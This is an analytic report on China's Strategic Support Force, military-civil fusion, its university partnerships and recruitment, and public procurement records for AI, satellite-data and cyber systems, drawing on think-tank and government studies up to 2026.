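# China's Strategic Support Force and military-civil fusion in AI and space

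## What the Strategic Support Force was and what military-civil fusion meant

The Strategic Support Force (SSF) handled space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. The branch existed from 31 December 2015 to 19 April 2024, when China's leadership broke it into three smaller forces. It answered directly to the Central Military Commission, the body through which Xi Jinping commands the PLA.

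Military-civil fusion (MCF) is China's policy of joining its civilian and defence sectors so that the military can draw on civilian technology, people and money. The policy mattered a good deal to the SSF because universities and private firms do much of the work on satellite imagery, machine learning and network security, which are dual-use technologies (they have both civilian and military uses). The SSF therefore signed agreements with universities and bought AI software from companies.

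### Why the PLA built the force

Chinese planners concluded from the 1991 Gulf War that information technology had given the United States an overwhelming advantage but had made its forces dependent on satellites and data links that an enemy could attack. *China's Strategic Support Force* (Costello and McReynolds, 2018), a study for the US National Defense University, traces the SSF to those conclusions.

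By the end of the 2000s the PLA had navigation and surveillance satellites, jammers and capable hackers, but its organisation had hardly changed. One department of the General Staff spied on foreign networks, another attacked them, and a third defended China's own. The General Staff and the General Armament Department shared control of satellites and launch sites, while the air force and the missile force each argued that it should be in charge of space.

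The reforms that began in late 2015 abolished those general departments and put most of their space, cyber and electronic warfare units under the SSF. Costello and McReynolds think Chinese leaders did this mainly so that the military could attack an enemy's satellites, networks and radio links as one operation at the start of a war, which units in separate departments would have struggled to plan together. They consider efficiency, the reason many accounts give, less important. The nearest model was US Strategic Command, which had a similarly wide range of tasks.

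The PLA took what Costello and McReynolds call a "bricks, not clay" approach. It moved whole units into the SSF and renamed them, but kept their addresses, telephone numbers and key staff. This greatly helps outside researchers trace the units. Costello and McReynolds matched these details across hundreds of public tenders, contracts and research papers. They also used the five-digit cover numbers that the PLA gives its units in public documents (32001 to 32099 for the SSF). Even so, they could fully confirm the transfer of only three of twelve bureaus that had handled the General Staff's cyber espionage and signals interception. They attributed this to incomplete public data and thought the others had moved too.

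### The two departments and their data

The SSF had two operational halves of equal rank. The Space Systems Department ran China's launch sites, the stations and ships that track and control satellites, the Yaogan reconnaissance satellites, military satellite communications, and the PLA's use of Beidou, the Chinese counterpart to GPS. The Network Systems Department took over the twelve interception bureaus, the General Staff's network attack units, and at least some of its jamming units. The SSF also absorbed the PLA's one known psychological warfare base, although Costello and McReynolds could not tell where it fit in the structure. The Joint Staff Department, which was outside the SSF, remained responsible for defending the PLA's own networks.

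Judging by the nature of their work, both halves probably collected far more than people could read or look at unaided. An imaging satellite sends down pictures on every pass whether or not anything has changed below, and a unit that taps a busy link collects all its traffic, most of it irrelevant.

The Pentagon's annual report to Congress, the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), states that China had more than 359 intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance satellites in January 2024, over three times as many as in 2018. It also gives a total of more than 500 after a year in which China launched 67. These figures do not add up, so the two counts probably use different definitions. Both cover the whole country, including over 100 commercial Jilin-1 imaging satellites, so they give an upper bound on what the SSF operated.

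The need for speed adds to the problem. The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a PLA textbook, calls for near-real-time reconnaissance and the fusion of information about targets and terrain. Fusion here means combining what different sensors have picked up (a radar image, a radio signal, a weather reading) into one picture while it is still useful. Burke, a researcher at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI), notes these requirements in *PLA Reorganizes Space Information Support and Assurance Mission* and describes organisational and technical bottlenecks that slow this process.

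*New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025), a study from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, reports that commanders using manual command systems spent about 85 per cent of their time processing information and 15 per cent making decisions, and that networked systems reversed the ratio. The exact reversal looks more like a slogan than a measurement, but it illustrates what the PLA hopes to gain from networking.

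The PLA calls the building of AI and related technologies into its forces "intelligentization". It follows "informatization", the earlier drive to connect those forces through digital networks, and Burke places the PLA somewhere between the two. For the SSF, the most obvious use of AI was the initial sorting of data. Software could flag a ship in a satellite image or sort intercepted messages by subject, for example, so that an analyst saw only a small part of the data.

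### Where military-civil fusion came from

The idea of military-civil fusion predates the term. In the early 1980s Deng Xiaoping was looking for ways to make economic development and military modernisation help each other, under a label translated as "civil-military integration". Hu Jintao, Xi Jinping's predecessor, introduced the newer term at the 2007 party congress, when he called for China to fuse its civilian and military sectors in its own way. According to *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Central Military Commission under Xi made military-civil fusion an official military strategy in 2015. The Five-Year Plan for 2011–2015 referred to it four times, and the next plan ten times.

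Xi also set up a national commission to oversee the policy. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, counts more than 35 investment funds dedicated to military-civil fusion since 2015, with a planned total of over $68.5 billion. It warns against taking that total at face value, because there is some evidence that funds overstate what they have raised and do not spend all of it.

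In practice MCF has had two aims. One is to move civilian technology into the military. The Central Military Commission, for example, set up a "rapid-response" group in Shenzhen, a centre of the Chinese technology industry, to find commercial products with military uses. The other is to open defence contracts to competition. State-owned defence enterprises, the large government-owned arms and aerospace groups, had long kept most of this business for themselves. Since 2015 the authorities have built public platforms on which outside companies can see tenders and bid. (This is also the reason outsiders can study PLA purchasing at all: an open tender needs a public notice.)

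Progress on the second aim has been slow. According to CNAS, companies that want military work still face difficult licensing and secrecy requirements, and the rules shut out firms with foreign investors, including those from Hong Kong and Macau. That excludes many of China's leading technology companies unless officials make an exception. Xi also appears to have given up on reforming the large state enterprises whose monopolies discourage private bidders.

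Beijing now uses the term "military-civil fusion" less. Alex Stone, a defence analyst, wrote in Defense One that it had "all but disappeared from official documents" even as the state strengthened and extended the policy behind it. Later events fit that description. In April 2024 Xi told one of the SSF's successors to deepen the fusion of military and civilian information resources, and in July 2024, according to the Pentagon, a party plenum adopted reforms to defence science and industry meant to spur fusion. Searching only for the phrase would therefore miss some of the activity.

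### How far firms and universities have to help

In January 2020, Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, said that Chinese law obliges companies and researchers to share technology with the military. Analysts disagree about how accurate that claim is.

Stone and Wood's CASI report, *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, describes MCF as a state-led and state-directed plan to use "all levers of state and commercial power". It contrasts this with the American practice of civil-military integration, which a US congressional office had defined as cooperation between government and commercial facilities. If MCF is state-directed in this way, a company's willingness to take part matters little, since the party controls its licences, its credit and the courts it would have to appeal to.

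Commentators who take this view also cite Chinese law. The National Security Law of 2015 requires every citizen and enterprise to safeguard national security, and the National Defense Law of 1997 provides for punishing those who refuse their defence obligations. The party has also been placing more of its committees inside technology companies.

CNAS, by contrast, found no statute that makes participation in MCF compulsory. The party's constitution, which some Americans have cited as a legal mandate, binds only party members and merely names MCF in a list of strategies. China's legislature had a draft MCF law by 2018 but made little progress on it over the next two years. The general security laws are vague, and the 1997 law brought few private companies into defence work in its first two decades. Relying on coercion would also be impractical. A modern weapon has tens of thousands of parts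 from thousands of suppliers, and although officials can force one firm to hand over one invention, they cannot manage that many working relationships by threat.

CNAS supports this with examples of companies resisting government requests. When the internet regulator asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi first stalled and then supplied it as paper printouts. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank data for a credit-scoring scheme. Participation is also low. Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that 2 per cent of private high-tech companies did defence work, mostly in auxiliary roles, up from under 1 per cent in 2010.

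Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Didi and Alibaba were dealing with civilian regulators over commercially valuable data, and a firm might respond quite differently to the army. The 2 per cent figure is also ambiguous. Companies may be staying away, or the PLA and its favoured state suppliers may be keeping them out. In the second case, the figure is no guide to what would happen if the PLA insisted. Nor does the evidence about companies apply to universities, several hundred of which take military funding, teach military students or do defence research.

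The two camps are closer than their language suggests. CNAS accepts that the party-state could take a technology it badly wanted, with or without a law. They disagree about how often this happens. The incentive account is better supported, because most of what central and local governments have done under MCF is offer money, contracts and easier licensing. However, that finding dates from 2021, when the party was tightening its hold on private companies.

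Public records of contracts and agreements should capture a fair share of the cooperation if the PLA mostly pays for what it gets, but they would miss much of it if the PLA mostly gives orders, because that cooperation would leave no contract.

### The split of 2024

On 19 April 2024 the leadership dissolved the SSF and put three forces directly under the Central Military Commission. Two were essentially the SSF's space and network departments, renamed, and the third was new. The table follows the accounts of the Department of War, the Takshashila Institution and Burke.

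| Successor force | Origin | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Aerospace Force | Space Systems Department | Satellite control, launch, tracking of objects in space, missile early warning |
| Cyberspace Force | Network Systems Department | Cyber operations, electronic warfare, technical reconnaissance, psychological and influence operations |
| Information Support Force | New in 2024, with functions from other parts of the SSF | Networks and communications for the whole PLA, and a growing share of satellite information for commanders |

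Beijing has given only general reasons for the change. The Takshashila Institution suggests three: a wish for tighter central control over forces the leadership considers decisive, the SSF's failure to break down the barriers between its space and network halves, and corruption. The evidence for corruption is thin. Ju Qiansheng, the SSF's last commander, disappeared from view shortly before the split, without official explanation. In a May 2026 survey reported by The Washington Times (2026), CASI describes the purpose as better joint operations across all domains.

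The division of labour is still not entirely clear. The Department of War says that the Cyberspace Force handles technical reconnaissance, but also that the Information Support Force centralises technical intelligence collection. The second description repeats, almost word for word, Costello and McReynolds's 2018 description of the whole SSF, so it may have been carried over from older accounts. The department also judges that the PLA's cyber forces are probably still dealing with organisational problems from the SSF's breakup.

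Since then, the Central Military Commission has been transferring space information support from the Aerospace Force to the Information Support Force. This work involves receiving satellite data, processing it, combining it with other sources and sending it on in a form that commanders or weapons can use. Burke found that most of the functional groups involved had moved by February 2026, but could not tell whether the PLA intends to transfer the rest. The Aerospace Force still tracks and controls satellites and launches. The growing commercial space sector is also taking on part of the work.

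Base 35, which handles mapping, weather data and some of the work on Beidou, is the hardest unit to place. Burke found no clear sign that it had joined the Information Support Force, and thinks the two forces may share it for now. Cases like this make older records harder to interpret. A 2022 contract that names the SSF as buyer may concern a unit that now belongs to any of the three successors, and probably only the unit's cover number or address can show which one.

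### From intent to use

Public evidence about the SSF and its civilian partners varies in strength, and weak evidence is easily mistaken for strong evidence. A cooperation agreement between a military unit and a university shows that both sides wanted to work together, or wanted to be seen to. An award notice, the published statement that a military buyer has given a contract to a named supplier, shows that the buyer placed an order. It usually means that the buyer had a need and set aside money for it.

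Neither document shows that the supplier delivered the system, that it worked, or that anyone used it. Proving delivery would require an acceptance or payment record. Proving that the system worked would require test results, and proving use would require something like an account of an exercise or the technical traces of an operation. The PLA rarely publishes any of these for sensitive equipment.

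The PLA does not always get a working system when it orders one. In March 2024 He Weidong, then a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, complained to military delegates about poor-quality equipment and false reports to the commission itself, according to the Department of War. If the commission could not rely on what it was told about the PLA's purchases, outsiders can hardly rely on an award notice to show that a system works.

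## Agreements, recruitment and joint research with universities

The SSF was fairly open about its dealings with universities, since it wanted their graduates to apply. Recruiting notices, campus news pages and military newspapers name partner universities and sometimes the officers who signed the agreements. They contain very little about the results of the work.

The broadest survey of this material is 王 (Wang, 2024), *原中共戰略支援部隊與產官學研技術合作策略之研究* (roughly, "A study of the former SSF's strategies for technical cooperation with industry, government and academia"), from Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research (INDSR). It sorts the SSF's outside cooperation into seven channels, from offices in technology parks to purchasing. Its notes cite Xinhua (China's state news agency), the PLA's own news site, recruitment pages, Baidu's online encyclopaedia and a few Western reports,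 so its evidence on the SSF's university ties is mostly what the PLA and its partners chose to publish.

In the CASI paper *Achieving the PLA's Strategic Support Force talent needs through MCF*, Herbert treats the SSF's recruitment policies and university ties as evidence that China was building MCF into its military modernisation.

### The framework agreements of 2017 and 2018

In July 2017 the SSF signed a framework agreement with nine institutions on training people for "new-type combat forces". Six were universities: the University of Science and Technology of China, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Xi'an Jiaotong University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Nanjing University and Harbin Institute of Technology. The other three were state-owned defence companies: CASC and CASIC, which build rockets and missiles, and CETC, which makes electronics.

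Only the Beijing and Harbin institutes belong to the Seven Sons of National Defense, the seven universities with the longest and closest ties to the defence industry. The SSF was therefore seeking partners well beyond the universities the PLA usually worked with.

According to 王, who relies on a Xinhua report, the parties agreed to exchange experts, to train specialists and let them move between institutions, to set up research teams, and to study advanced technology together. 王 reports no budget, student numbers or resulting projects. 王 also writes that the SSF could then put resources into joint projects and receive the findings and the trained researchers, but cites no source for this, so the passage is best read as a description of what the agreement made possible.

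In 2018, the SSF signed framework agreements with four more state enterprises. 王 names two, China Communications Construction and PowerChina. Both are civil engineering groups, and one stated aim was to advance key construction projects, so the agreements probably concerned buildings and launch sites more than software.

The SSF had also opened a liaison office in Zhongguancun, Beijing's main technology district, at the end of 2016. Thirteen military bodies set up such offices there so that local companies could learn what the armed forces needed. More than 200 firms in the surrounding district already held certificates for defence work. The number that the SSF dealt with through this office is unknown.

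### The Space Engineering University

The SSF ran two universities. The Information Engineering University, based in Zhengzhou, belonged to the Network Systems Department and trained people for cyber operations, cryptography and mapping. The Space Engineering University, on three campuses in Beijing, belonged to the Space Systems Department. The Space Engineering University's civilian ties are better documented, largely because of *The Role of the Space Engineering University in the PLA Strategic Support Force*, a 2020 China Brief article by the CASI analyst Marcus Clay.

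Major General Zhou Zhixin, the university's president from 2017, was a pioneer of Chinese satellite imaging who had run a bureau of the SSF. He was also a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's leading civilian research body. 王 describes Zhou's research team as working on the automatic detection of moving targets at sea and on processing satellite data in bulk. The SSF thus had serious expertise of its own in this field.

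By 2018 the university had faculty exchanges with Peking University and with Beihang University, an aerospace university in Beijing and another of the Seven Sons. Engineers from CASC and CASIC gave guest lectures. The university's "strategic partnership" with the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences included shared courses and let students transfer credits.

In April 2019 the Space Engineering University signed an agreement with Xi'an Jiaotong University, one of the SSF's partners from 2017, to cooperate on training, research, academic affairs, recruitment and publicity for admissions. Senior leaders from both universities attended the ceremony, which China Brief takes as a sign that the partnership mattered. The 2017 agreement may also have settled little, if Xi'an Jiaotong needed another on much the same subjects two years later.

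The university could also offer a partner money and facilities. From 2019 it hosted a "workstation" of the National Defense Science and Technology Special Innovation Zone, a programme that probably belongs to the Central Military Commission's science and technology arm. Clay thinks the workstation was for research on spatial information technology, which includes satellite imaging and digital mapping. Several civilian universities, including Anhui and Jilin, reportedly received money from the same programme for both secret and open projects. Clay knew of only one other workstation, at a CASC laboratory, where the funders had promised not to interfere with the research and to judge the results afterwards.

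The Space Engineering University also housed at least two national defence laboratories, one for laser propulsion and one for electronic information systems. Clay could not tell whether they had any connection with the workstation.

China Brief concludes that the university was probably a leading test site for MCF among the PLA's academies. That may be right, but the evidence consists of the university's arrangements with partners, and much of it comes from the SSF's own social media account, the PLA's newspaper and the partners' websites.

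### How such an agreement could work

For example, a laboratory at Xi'an Jiaotong might have a good method for finding small objects in photographs. Under the research part of the 2019 agreement, staff from the Space Engineering University could bring it a problem, such as picking out ships through thin cloud, along with sample images that a civilian laboratory could not otherwise get. A doctoral student might then spend two years on the problem and learn what the military needs.

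SSF recruiters then visit the campus with the university's approval, and the student applies for a post as an officer or civilian employee. The student joins a unit already knowing the method and can call a former supervisor if it fails. 王 considers these personal ties important because recruits stay in touch with teachers and classmates and can act as go-betweens for years, even after they leave for a large company.

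Military students could also take courses at civilian universities. With credit transfer, a cadet could count a machine learning course at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences towards a military degree. The air force has done something similar on a larger scale. According to China-US Focus, it launched a "3+1" programme with Tsinghua University in 2011, in which selected school-leavers spent three years in Tsinghua's aerospace department and then moved to the air force for the fourth.

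These arrangements can fail at several points. Secrecy rules may keep the sample images out of the civilian laboratory. The professor may prefer work that can be published in an international journal. The student may get a better offer from a technology company, and a university's promise to help with recruitment does not oblige anyone to enlist.

No public source documents the whole route for a named student or piece of software. The closest evidence is that the Space Engineering University reportedly hired at least three instructors or other staff with graduate degrees from foreign universities. These hires show that the university could attract well-qualified civilians, although they did not come through its partnerships.

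### Recruiting technical staff

The force took in technical staff in three main ways. It trained school-leavers at its own academies, hired civilian employees and, from 2017, recruited young officers directly from civilian universities twice a year.

The academies had trouble competing for students. Military universities admit students in an early round that binds applicants, which should help them secure some strong candidates, but Clay's figures for science students from Beijing show the Space Engineering University well behind its military rival, the National University of Defense Technology.

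| Entrance examination scores | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Engineering University, average | 590.8 | 594.6 | 575.5 |
| Space Engineering University, highest | 606 | 619 | 619 |
| National University of Defense Technology, average | 620 | 634 | 628 |
| Tsinghua University, highest | 671 | 685 | 681 |

In each of these years, the best entrant to the SSF's university scored lower than the average entrant to its rival. China Brief reports a small upward trend in the scores, but this is true only of the highest scores, as the average fell by 19 points in 2019. The figures cover a single city and a small university. Clay puts the SSF university's undergraduate body at 373 cadets, but that number comes from admissions data and may be one year's intake.

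With so few cadets of its own, the SSF had to rely on civilian graduates. At first it recruited officers mainly in science and engineering and from universities that received extra government funding under schemes such as the 211 and 985 Projects. The 211 Project supported about 100 universities, and the 985 Project supported 39 of them (Fritz, 2021, *The foundation for innovation under military-civil fusion*). Later the SSF opened some posts to graduates of other universities and subjects. 王 infers that it did so because it had many vacancies, which is reasonable, as an employer with plenty of good applicants has little reason to lower its requirements.

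In March 2024, weeks before its dissolution, the SSF advertised about 500 posts. South China Morning Post's *Strategic Support Force* lists the fields as computer science, AI and big data, and aerospace technology, with a preference for candidates from top-tier universities. 王 cites an officer-recruitment notice of 16 March 2024, which may be the same one. The advertisement is good evidence of which skills the force was short of or expected to need. How many posts it filled, and with whom, is not public.

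In a 2022 recruitment brochure, an SSF unit with the cover number 61161 told students that it had bases in large cities including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, and that it worked on difficult problems in information security. It claimed nearly 400 senior specialists, almost 200 staff with doctorates and nearly 900 with master's degrees. The brochure was meant to impress applicants, but if its figures are accurate, this one unit had a research staff the size of one or more large university departments.

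There is much less evidence about how well the SSF retained its people. 王 cites a study of Huawei employees' CVs that found some had served in military hacking units. These employees are specialists whom the PLA trained and then lost to a private company, but the CVs don't show the rate at which such specialists left. 王 concludes that such employees very probably also pass intelligence to the SSF or the Ministry of State Security, though a past job in a military unit is weak evidence for that.

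### Joint research that names the SSF

A paper or laboratory is evidence about the SSF only if one of the partners belonged to it, and a partner's name does not always make this obvious. The NDU Press study by Costello and McReynolds places the Information Engineering University in the Network Systems Department, along with the 54th, 56th, 57th and 58th Research Institutes. The 56th, in Wuxi, developed the Sunway supercomputers. The General Staff's former electronic warfare college went to the National University of Defense Technology, which was not part of the SSF.

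The clearest case by this test is a research project on 5G mobile networks that Huawei carried out with the Information Engineering University. 王 takes it from the CNAS study of military-civil fusion, and names both partners and the subject but gives no date or findings.

Most of the better-known examples of joint research with the PLA did not involve the SSF itself. Bloomberg reported in 2019 that Huawei employees had worked with various PLA bodies on at least ten research projects over a decade. In one, the researchers trained software on 240,000 comments from online videos to classify the emotions in them. Another dealt with collecting and analysing satellite images, which is the kind of work the SSF needed, but Huawei's partner was the National University of Defense Technology.

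The paper on video comments lists military unit 78156 as one author's affiliation. That number is outside the SSF's own block of cover numbers, but this does not quite rule out an SSF unit, because the SSF's unit 61161 also kept a number outside the block.

The search company Baidu set up a laboratory with CETC to develop AI for military command systems. Baidu and the speech-recognition company iFlytek also sponsored a language-processing contest under the guidance of the Central Military Commission's Equipment Development Department. Both projects show that leading AI companies were willing to work with the Chinese military. The SSF may have benefited, but there is no public evidence that it did.

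王 also counts one SSF unit's open call for solutions as outside cooperation. The unit published a list of more than ten technical problems and let anyone volunteer to solve them, whatever their rank or qualifications. Volunteers received money they could spend flexibly and faced no penalty for an honest failure. PLA media reported in 2023 that many results had gone straight into exercises, one of the few claims of actual use in the record. But the volunteers in that account are commanders, technical experts and equipment operators, so the scheme seems to have drawn on the unit's own staff and offers little evidence about universities.

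Fritz, who studied universities and MCF across the whole PLA, judged in 2021 that it was still difficult to tell whether the policy would succeed, since both the policy and the universities were at an early stage. Success is also hard to judge because basic research takes a long time to produce results, and the president of Beijing Institute of Technology said in 2020 that universities should concentrate on such research under MCF. A lack of visible products within a few years would therefore not prove that an agreement had failed.

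### Since the split

The leadership has been rebuilding this system around the three successor forces. For about a decade, military education in information warfare had centred almost entirely on the Information Engineering University, according to Margin Research's *The PLA Goes Back to School* (2025). In May 2025 the defence ministry announced a separate engineering university for the Information Support Force (Jiang, *New academies to boost military training*, 2025). The party has also approved a new civilian university to help integrate ground and space systems for communications, navigation and reconnaissance. Burke expects it to ease the transfer of work between the Aerospace Force and the Information Support Force.

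The 2025 recruitment figures were the first to give separate quotas for the three forces, and the China Aerospace Studies Institute finds that they show a new priority on highly specialised non-commissioned officers.

The most recent sign of joint work on AI is the Air Target Agent System, which analyses satellite images and was described in the Space Engineering University's journal in April 2026. According to Kong (2026), in *China touts AI 'brain' to speed up satellite targeting*, a large language model breaks a request into smaller tasks, chooses an image-analysis program for each and coordinates the results. If a step fails, the system tries to recover without human help. Earlier software could recognise objects in images, but this system is also supposed to draw conclusions from what it finds and act on them.

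Wang Lei, the researcher Kong quotes, works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the article's keywords include the academy's Aerospace Information Research Institute, so the work seems to be at least partly civilian. The academy's links with the Space Engineering University go back to the credit-transfer scheme of 2018, but a journal can publish outsiders' work without such links, and publication does not mean the Aerospace Force is a customer.

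The researchers say the system cuts analysis time, which suggests they have compared it with an older method. They do not present it as a fielded weapon. Wang said the team would "further explore deployment and optimisation strategies" in larger and more realistic settings, which is how researchers usually describe a prototype.

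## What purchasing records show about AI, satellite data and cyber tools

Purchasing notices are better evidence than university agreements of what the SSF wanted enough to pay for, because they often give the product, price, buyer and seller, while university agreements rarely mention a product or a price. Much of what outsiders know about these notices comes from three studies of AI-related notices by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The study of 2020 has separate figures for the SSF, but the other two, on 2023 and 2024, treat the PLA as a whole.

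### How researchers counted the AI contracts of 2020

*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) draws on 66,207 purchasing records that PLA units and state-owned defence enterprises published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public awards of equipment contracts, for items ranging from toilet seats to combat drones. The researchers searched the contract names for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and found 523 matches. They read these and removed 180 that had no clear connection with AI, such as contracts for military education that matched the Chinese word for "learning". That left 343 contracts, or 1.9 per cent of the public awards.

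The count of 343 AI purchases uses a very broad definition of AI. It includes off-the-shelf drones, automatic weather monitoring and "intelligent" power distribution, whether or not the product involved machine learning. One SSF launch centre ordered the "autonomous and controllable" conversion of a software management system. In Chinese procurement that phrase usually means technology free of foreign control, so the centre was probably replacing foreign software. The count also includes another SSF unit's "smart pressurizer".

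Sorting the contracts by use was harder still. The researchers' labels matched those of an AI research assistant in half of cases at first, and in 62 per cent after corrections, so the totals for each use are rough.

The contracts were small, averaging $240,000 among the 205 that gave a value, and the largest was worth $3 million. Fedasiuk and colleagues estimate that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, or 1.9 per cent of an equipment budget of about $86 billion. They call this a floor because the most expensive AI projects are probably secret, but it could also be too high. The estimate assumes that AI's share of the money equals its share of the number of contracts, although the same budget pays for warships and missiles.

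### The SSF's share

The SSF awarded 65 of the AI contracts, more than any other branch of the PLA. But it also published far more equipment contracts of every kind than the other branches did, so its lead in AI contracts is not strong evidence of a special interest in AI.

| Branch | AI share | AI-related contracts | All public equipment contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground Force | 8.5% | 58 | 682 |
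| Rocket Force | 5.8% | 4 | 69 |
| Air Force | 5.0% | 10 | 199 |
| Navy | 4.6% | 51 | 1,102 |
| SSF | 3.9% | 65 | 1,674 |

AI made up a smaller share of the SSF's contracts than of any other branch's. The share for the other four branches combined was 6 per cent, and at that rate the SSF would have awarded about 100 AI contracts. The rocket and satellite maker CASC, which is also in the data, awarded 82, more than the SSF did.

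The figures show that the SSF regularly bought AI-related equipment in 2020, and the low share of AI in its purchases doesn't prove a lack of interest. The SSF ran launch sites and tracking stations, which needed a steady supply of ordinary hardware, and those orders lowered the AI percentage. It also did some of the PLA's most secret work, so it may have kept more of its AI purchases out of public view than the Ground Force did.

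### What the SSF ordered

Most of the 65 contracts were for intelligence and reconnaissance, information warfare, or autonomous vehicles. In August 2020 the SSF ordered a "geospatial information perception and intelligent analysis subsystem" from Beijing Uxsino Software. Geospatial information is data tied to a location, including satellite images. Uxsino's main business is data-processing software similar to Oracle's, so the subsystem may have been as much for storing and retrieving this data as for recognising objects in it.

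The SSF awarded Nanjing Britronics Machinery a $1.1 million contract for an automatic high-altitude image detection system, one of its most expensive public AI contracts. Fedasiuk and colleagues group the contract with intelligence and data fusion, but Britronics makes weather radars and satellite imaging equipment. It advertises a similarly named product that measures weather phenomena between 36 and 200 kilometres above the ground. Such measurements would be useful to the SSF for launching rockets, but much less useful for finding ships. A mapping institute in Xi'an that came from the former General Staff also bought positioning algorithms and software for modelling the ocean and climate.

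An SSF unit ordered a "multilingual intelligent text processing system" from Nanjing Glaucus-Tech in November 2020. The company advertises a speech system that translates into Chinese with 80 per cent accuracy. At that level, an analyst could use it to pick out recordings worth a human translator's time, but could not rely on it for names, numbers or exact wording. The unit ordered a text system, so the accuracy figure may not apply. The order would suit the Network Systems Department, which intercepted communications, but the unit's identity is unknown.

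EverSec, a network security company, won a contract the same month for an AI platform to detect cyber threats and give early warning. Such a system monitors network traffic for signs of an attack, so it is mainly defensive. EverSec also supports China's national computer emergency response team and sells tools for blocking and censoring websites. The SSF's Information Engineering University bought a platform with almost the same name in 2020, and the two records may describe one purchase. If so, the platform may have been for teaching or for the university's own network, since defending the PLA's networks was the Joint Staff Department's job.

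In November the university also ordered a system for clustering online opinion. Clustering software groups similar posts so an analyst can see the main topics and how they change without reading every message. Fedasiuk and colleagues discuss the order as part of the PLA's interest in manipulating public opinion. The SSF had a psychological warfare base, which could use such software to find a receptive audience abroad.

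The supplier makes this reading less certain. Zhengzhou Meicheng Electronic Technology is an electronics wholesaler, and the three related products it displays cost between $6,000 and $56,000. They record which websites people on a network visit and link that activity to the users' real names. A university could use them to monitor its own cadets. The award shows that an SSF institution wanted to analyse online opinion, but it does not show whose.

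Some of the SSF's other orders had little obvious connection with space or cyber warfare. It bought drones from Lyncon for use in or near Lhasa, in Tibet, where, according to public reports, it has tested drones for resupplying troops near the Indian border. One of its academies paid $630,000 for a drone simulation and training centre. In the summer of 2020, the SSF ordered autonomous underwater vehicles from Tianhe Defense for unclear reasons.

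The evidence on DataExa, a company that compares itself to the American data firm Palantir, is weaker. DataExa sells a war-gaming program and a "knowledge map", a linked database of facts on subjects such as US aircraft carriers, their escorts and overseas bases. It lists the SSF among its clients, but Fedasiuk and colleagues could not confirm its sales from the purchasing records. The claim is plausible, though companies have a reason to advertise a prestigious military customer.

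### Private suppliers and state-owned giants

The records from 2020 identify 273 suppliers of AI-related equipment, few of which faced US restrictions at the time. Private companies made up 166 of the 273 suppliers (61 per cent), and most were young firms with fewer than 50 employees. The percentage is a share of suppliers, not of contracts or money. It covers all the buyers in the data, including state-owned enterprises, and there is no separate figure for the SSF.

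McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They used hundreds of keywords, whereas the earlier researchers used 14, and had a language model check the results. The increase from 343 contracts to 2,857 therefore doesn't measure growth in the PLA's purchases.

The analysis focused on the 338 suppliers that won at least two contracts and divided them into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", companies that do not report state ownership. Nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but these were worth only $100.8 million, compared with $242.9 million for state-owned enterprises. The average contract was worth about $170,000 for nontraditional vendors and $747,000 for state-owned enterprises.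 More than a fifth of the notices in each group gave no price. The electronics group CETC won 90 contracts. iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to the speech-recognition company iFlytek, was the only nontraditional vendor to win at least 20.

A nontraditional vendor can still have close ties to the state. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded the drone maker Sichuan Tengden in 2016, and two provincial-level governments invested in it. Tengden later sold the Rocket Force a medium-sized combat drone. The sale is one of the first known cases of a company outside the state-owned sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapon system.

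The satellite-data company PIESAT sells software that combines satellite images with radar data, as well as automatic target recognition and combat simulations. Its PLA contracts included one for about $573,000 for a system to analyse large datasets with AI, and another for a system to display and search data about the ocean. Neither contract's title mentions satellites, and PIESAT sells many other products, including a drone training simulator that the PLA bought for $222,000. The contracts show that a satellite-data specialist was working for the PLA, but not that the SSF was the customer.

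The whole study has the same problem, because McFaul and colleagues count contracts by supplier, not by military branch. The SSF also existed for only the first fifteen and a half months of the two years they cover. Any later orders for its old missions would have come from the successor forces.

Purchasing records show that at least two of the SSF's university partners did paid, applied work for Chinese military buyers, whatever the 2017 framework agreement itself produced. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which signed the agreement, won 15 AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. Beijing Institute of Technology, another signatory, was among the top 15 suppliers. Each had also won three contracts in the 2020 data.

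### What the PLA asked for

Requests for proposals often describe the desired product in more detail than the later award notices do. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many concern the SSF's former missions, although the paper does not break them down by branch.

Some of the space requests were for software to calculate a satellite's orbit, detect changes in it, or predict the satellite's capabilities. Others were for ways to watch high-orbiting satellites from lower ones. These capabilities would help China protect its own satellites or attack others. The requests were short, and the researchers often could not tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital mechanics. The Chinese word for "target" is also ambiguous because it can mean any object a sensor is meant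 to detect.

The PLA also wanted to combine satellite photographs, satellite radar and video so that software could recognise and track things on the ground. A few of the more ambitious projects would have added data from civilian and even foreign-owned satellites. PLA textbooks describe this fusion problem, and the requests suggest that the PLA was still looking for solutions in 2024.

One request for cyber defence described a platform to search for intruders, lure them into decoy systems and trace them to their source. Another was for a tool to test encryption methods, probably including one that the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA may want to read old encrypted messages as well as new ones. They included some cyber projects because of the large amounts of data involved, without being sure that the projects used AI.

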